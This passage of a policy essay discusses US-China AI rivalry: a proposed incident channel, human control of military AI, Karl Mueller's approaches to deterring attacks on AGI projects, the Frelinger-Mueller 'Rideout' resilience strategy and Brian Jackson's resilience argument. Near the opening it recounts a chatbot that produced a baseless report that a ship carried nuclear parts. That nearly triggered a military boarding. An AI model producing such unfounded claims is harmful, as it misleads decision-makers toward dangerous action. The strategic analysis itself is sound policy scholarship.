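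An incident from the spring shows how such a channel might be used. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, recounts a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The commentary suggests that the episode led to the incident channel. Neither government has linked them, and the commentary's main evidence is that CNN published the story two days before American and Chinese negotiators met.

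According to the same commentary, the channel was still only a concept in late September. The two sides had not agreed who would decide that an incident was a serious threat to national security, or when one government would have to tell the other. American officials had also kept chip export controls, one of China's main grievances, off the agenda. A hotline can help a government explain an accident, but it does little to reassure one that fears losing the AI race.

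Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

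Human control is a sensible safeguard against accidents, and a human caught the mistake in the cargo ship case. But it does not protect against a deliberate attack on a rival's AI project, because a president who ordered one would be exercising the control that the leaders endorsed.

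## Protecting AI projects and riding out the transition

Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, "Averting Attacks Against AGI Development", sorts the policies a government could use to prevent attacks on its AI projects into three approaches. A government can make an attack less likely to succeed ("protect and preempt"), make the consequences worse for the attacker ("threaten and respond"), or give its rival reasons to leave the projects alone ("reassure and reward"). Mueller writes mainly about the United States and China, but adds that most of his points apply to other attackers, including AI companies that might attack their commercial rivals.

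### Protect and preempt

One way to protect an AI project is to stop an attack before it reaches its target, by shooting down a missile or blocking an intrusion. A government can also hide facilities or mislead the attacker about which ones matter. It can harden what remains exposed, though Mueller notes that hardening means different things for a data centre facing missiles, software facing hackers and an employee facing murder or bribery. Developers can keep spare sites, some of them in allied countries, and prepare to rebuild quickly.

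Most of these measures do not depend on anyone believing a threat or promise. A Chinese general planning a strike would not have to guess whether Washington was bluffing, because the spare data centres would already exist. The drawback is that the defender bears most of the expense and delay before anyone attacks. Mueller observes that the more a government expects to gain from reaching AGI first, the more serious any hindrance to its own progress will seem. A government convinced that the race is decisive may therefore neglect protection, even though that conviction would alarm a rival most.

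Partial protection may achieve little, since an attacker can target the weakest point. Chips in a bunker are useless if someone can disable the unguarded transformers that power them.

Deterrence by denial normally works because a failed attack brings heavy losses, such as an army's tanks. Cyberattacks can be too cheap for failure to deter the attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful intrusion is worth 100 to the attacker and each attempt costs 1. If better security cuts the chance of success from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, it stops nine-tenths of the intrusions that would have succeeded. But each attempt still brings the attacker an average of 2 at a cost of 1, so the attempts will continue.

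The "preempt" half of the approach means damaging the enemy's ability to attack before the enemy can use it, for instance by breaking into a hacking unit's servers and wiping its tools. This would itself be the kind of attack the government wants to avert. Mueller warns that such a move between the United States and China could escalate, possibly to a major war. He also notes that a preemptive war may be legal, but a merely preventive one usually is not.

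### Threaten and respond

Threats of retaliation appeal to a government that cannot protect everything. They may also be cheaper than protection, at least for the United States, which already pays for armed forces designed to fight China. Attacks by hackers, secret agents or missiles put few of the attacker's people in danger, unlike an invasion, which risks heavy losses. The defender therefore has to threaten the attacking country itself, and the attacker has to believe the threat.

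Mueller describes several ways to make a limited threat more convincing. Leaders can commit themselves in public, so that backing down would be politically costly. They can also say exactly what would trigger retaliation, though an enemy may then do everything short of it. Many leaders dislike limiting their own options, and Mueller points out that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. At the extreme, a government could automate its response, like the doomsday machine that the strategist Herman Kahn imagined. This would remove any doubt about the threat, but it would also make mistakes impossible to correct.

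Another option on Mueller's list is to put AI facilities near civilians, so that a strike on them looks more likely to escalate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's MAIM proposal instead recommends keeping them away from civilians. A remote data centre would be safer for the public but also a more tempting target. Few elected governments would want to tell voters that they had built one near a city to deter an attack.

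This approach is weakest against attacks that nobody can attribute, as a simple formula shows:

force of a threat = chance of identifying the attacker × chance of retaliating × harm the retaliation would do

Suppose an attack would gain the attacker 10 and the threatened retaliation would cause a loss of 50. After a missile strike, the victim might have a 90 per cent chance of identifying the attacker and an 80 per cent chance of then retaliating. The attacker's expected loss is 36, so it holds back. After well-hidden sabotage, those chances might be only 20 and 50 per cent, which makes the expected loss 5, too little to deter the attack. If better detective work raised the chance of identification to 60 per cent, the expected loss would rise to 15, enough to deter the sabotage without a harsher threat. This helps to explain why Mueller regards the ability to trace attacks as clearly worth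 having.

### Reassure and reward

A state considering an attack compares it with what it expects to happen if it does nothing, and its rival can make doing nothing more acceptable. Mueller suggests that American and Chinese companies could develop AI together or exchange technology, and that the United States could be more open about its plans for AGI. Even an international project that excluded China might reassure Beijing a little, if Chinese leaders thought America's allies would restrain it. A more radical possibility is to deliberately leave American AI facilities open to attack.

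This approach depends on trust, which is scarce. Mueller considers it ambitious to hope that Beijing would welcome an American monopoly on AGI, and expects reassurance to work better with other countries for now. Foreign audiences tend to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions, and when a government's words and actions differ, they judge it by its actions. The United States would struggle to reassure anyone while racing as fast as it could, but Mueller doubts that slowing down would change Chinese opinion much.

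Deliberate vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to punish bad behaviour. The American AI industry is so large, and so much of it is duplicated, that making it vulnerable enough would be hard. Private companies own most of it and would have to agree to this.

A government can also withdraw a reward it has promised. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. If Chinese hospitals had continuing access to an American medical AI, for example, Beijing would risk losing that access if it attacked. With a single large payment, it could attack once it had the money.

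### Where the approaches conflict

Any real policy will combine the three approaches, but some of their measures undermine others. Protecting AI projects conflicts with deliberately leaving them vulnerable, as in the dispute over MAIM. Sharing technology may reduce hostility, but it also helps the recipient build better weapons. Missiles that make a threat of retaliation believable also frighten the country within their range.

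Mueller therefore favours measures that solve one problem without making another much worse. Most kinds of protection qualify, because a reinforced roof or a spare power supply does little to help its owner attack anyone. He recommends that teams of experts play the attacker to find weak points, since the most dangerous ones may not be obvious. He also expects American companies to resist changes that make them less efficient unless someone convinces them that the danger is real.

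He advises the leader in the race not to exaggerate AGI's military potential if its rival is nervous. The US government has only limited control over such claims, because companies and individuals seeking investment have strong incentives to promote AGI. He also wants American and Chinese officials to look for common interests in AI. He finds it odd that many forecasters expect AI to transform the economy very rapidly but assume that relations between the two countries will stay the same.

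### The AGI Rideout strategy

In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller proposed a strategy based largely on protection. They argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding a strategic disaster over reaching AGI first, and they draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

The name recalls a term from nuclear planning. A force that can ride out an attack can absorb the enemy's first strike and then retaliate, so its commanders do not have to launch while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. In the early 1950s, American bombers might not have survived a first strike, because the air force planned to fly many of them from foreign bases that a surprise attack could have destroyed. A RAND team led by Albert Wohlstetter showed that keeping the bombers in the United States and using the foreign bases mainly for refuelling would be safer. In the early 1960s the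 United States also put missiles in hardened silos and submarines. The Soviet Union then had less to gain from a surprise attack, and American leaders had less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because a data centre that survives an attack can keep working but, unlike a surviving missile, cannot destroy the attacker's cities. Resilience makes an attack less useful without punishing the attacker, so Mazarr's plan adds the means to retaliate.

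*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blogger's critique of the strategy, lists five assumptions behind a sprint to AGI that Frelinger and Mueller consider too fragile to rely on together:

- The United States will reach AGI first.
- AGI will bring its advantages quickly.
- Rivals will not take dangerous preventive action in the meantime.
- The winner will have a lasting monopoly on those advantages.
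- Society will cope with the disruption.

Each of the five may be plausible alone, but if each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They are not really independent, though. If AGI brought its advantages quickly, a lasting monopoly would be more likely, which would make winning the race more valuable, but a frightened rival would also be more likely to attack.

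Rideout differs from plans to win the race, which depend heavily on the five assumptions, and from plans to slow it, which need an agreement that rivals would accept and keep. Spare data centres and better defences would be useful whether the United States came first or second, and whether AGI arrived in two years or 20, so officials who disagree about all of this could still agree to build them. Frelinger and Mueller want leaders to reach the age of advanced AI with as many options as possible.

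Frelinger and Mueller propose a programme with two parts. The first would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt, through measures that include hardening, dispersal, duplication and protection for key staff. The second would develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. According to the blogger, they would create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, and coordinate the work through the Strategic Capabilities Office, a Pentagon office that looks for new uses for existing weapons. The intelligence centre would watch for dangerous military uses of AI abroad so that the United States could develop countermeasures in time.

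### How resilience weakens the case for attacking

Suppose a Chinese leader wants to delay an American training run that would normally take six months. If the run depends on a single data centre, one successful strike halts it until the company rebuilds. If instead the run needs ten data centres and the company has 12, losing two causes no delay, and losing four extends the run to seven and a half months. To double the time to a year, the attacker would have to destroy seven, which would require a far larger attack and be far more likely to start a war. The example assumes that the company can divide the work among distant sites without losing much speed, which is difficult with today's methods.

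Countermeasures reduce American fear of Chinese AI. If the United States expects to blunt any new weapons that China develops with AI, it has less reason to sabotage Chinese laboratories or cut corners in its own. China would also gain less by using those weapons. Rideout might therefore reduce the danger of war even if China never adopted it.

Resilience offers less help against a nuclear threat. A leader who demanded that the United States stop its AI project could threaten Los Angeles, and spare data centres would not protect the city. The United States would have to rely on its own nuclear forces, as it does now. Rideout might leave a desperate rival with only the most extreme choices by making sabotage and small strikes less effective, though Mueller expects those extreme choices to be the easiest to deter.

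### Could protection alarm a rival?

The blogger suggests that Chinese leaders might see hardened American data centres as evidence that Washington expected a confrontation or planned to break away from its rivals. Similarly, in the 1970s, some American analysts took Soviet civil defence shelters as a sign that Moscow thought it could fight and win a nuclear war.

Mueller answers that most protective measures contain little that could threaten anyone. This is convincing for concrete walls and backup generators, but less so for missile defence, which belongs to the other half of Rideout. A system that could shoot down missiles guided by Chinese AI might also stop some of the nuclear missiles China relies on to retaliate. If the United States wants to appear defensive, it would do better to begin with measures that protect AI projects and be much more careful about missile defence.

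Washington could also welcome the same precautions in China. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, suggested that the nuclear balance might become more stable once both superpowers were sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. By the same reasoning, Chinese data centres that could survive an American attack would make Beijing less nervous, and Washington would lose little if it had no plans to attack them.

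The blogger also sees a contradiction in the plan for an intelligence centre. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that one state can tell when another is close to AGI, yet they rely on American intelligence to spot dangerous uses of AI early. The two tasks differ, because an army has to test a new drone swarm, build it in large numbers and train people to use it, and satellites can observe much of that. The objection is stronger for a new cyber weapon, which may leave no such traces.

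### What it would cost

The blogger says Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout a "relatively low-cost strategy", and thinks they do too little to support the claim. In the example of 12 data centres, the two spare ones add 20 per cent to construction costs. A company could recover much of that expense by using the spares to serve ordinary customers until an attack.

Guards, background checks and isolated networks slow research, and a new agency may add delays of its own. The blogger fears that engineers would spend time on defence instead of innovation, and doubts that private companies would coordinate as closely as the strategy requires. A company pays for its own security, but the whole country benefits if that security prevents a war, so companies will tend to buy too little unless the government pays for it or requires it.

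Rideout could still be less burdensome than the alternatives. A burden of a few per cent on American AI would be well worth accepting if it prevented even a small war with China. But someone who thought that a few months' delay would lose the race for good would consider accepting it a terrible mistake.

### If the advantage is real

The blogger's most serious objection is that AGI, unlike a nuclear warhead, might improve itself. If a rival's AGI could design a better successor every few months, riding out the transition would only postpone defeat.

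The outcome would depend on how quickly the defender could respond. The United States would be exposed a third of the time if a rival's AI produced a new kind of weapon once a year and each one took four months to counter. If the rival produced one every three months and countermeasures still took four, at least one weapon would always be unanswered. American AI would presumably speed up the countermeasures too, so the danger lies in a wide and growing gap between the two countries.

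Frelinger and Mueller offer resilience as a way to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without promising that it would close such a gap. Under Rideout, American companies could still try to reach AGI first. If they succeeded, the strategy would help to protect what they had built. If China succeeded, the United States would have more time to catch up, and its nuclear weapons would still protect its independence if Fearon is right. An overwhelming Chinese lead would be bad for the United States under any strategy, but it would be harder to endure if the country had spent everything on the sprint.

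The hardest case for Rideout is an American lead that really is decisive. Protecting American laboratories well would give China less hope of stopping them without reducing its reasons to fear them. Easing that fear would require reassurance, which Mueller himself expects to be difficult.

### Resilience as a way to compete

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), RAND researcher Brian Jackson argues that resilience would be worthwhile even if nobody attacked. He builds on earlier work that divides the AI competition into five races. Countries compete to develop AGI, use AI throughout their economies, dominate the global AI market, and turn AI into military power. They also have to avoid a race to the bottom in safety.

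Jackson expects accidents to affect all five. He borrows the idea of a "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems with many closely connected parts. Small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can understand them. Companies are now adding AI agents to systems like these. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, almost a quarter of companies already using AI made at least moderate use of agents, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

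A country's net gain from AI is therefore the benefit minus the cost of the damage. Jackson compares the race to AGI to a sprint, followed by a marathon in which each runner carries a load of stones. Suppose, with numbers that are not Jackson's, that advanced AI is worth 100 a year to each of two countries. The first gets it two years earlier but loses 40 a year to accidents and misuse, while the second loses 20. Eight years after the first country gets AI, each has gained 480, and from then on the second country is ahead.

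The head start would matter more if the leading country could reinvest its early gains to grow faster, or use them to dominate its rival before the longer competition was properly under way. Jackson's argument covers only futures between radical abundance and catastrophe, and within that range it is persuasive. It also gives a country that expects to lose the initial race a reason not to panic, since careful use of AI might still put it ahead later.

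Jackson's proposals for resilience extend well beyond data centres to individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and every level of government. They draw on lessons from civil defence and from American preparations after 2001 for terrorist attacks. A power company that can restore electricity after an AI agent's mistake could also restore it after a Chinese cyberattack. Companies may be more willing to pay for this kind of protection than for defences against a war they do not expect, because accidents already cost them money.

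A later RAND strategy, "Freedom of Action", has much in common with both papers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes it as advice to spend money now to keep the United States' options open. The strategy includes emergency plans, better ways to monitor AI at home and abroad, and technology for verifying possible agreements. But it also aims to secure American geopolitical advantage, a goal that Frelinger and Mueller rank below avoiding disaster. Chinese officials who already suspected the United States of seeking dominance would find that goal harder to accept than a plan for spare data centres.
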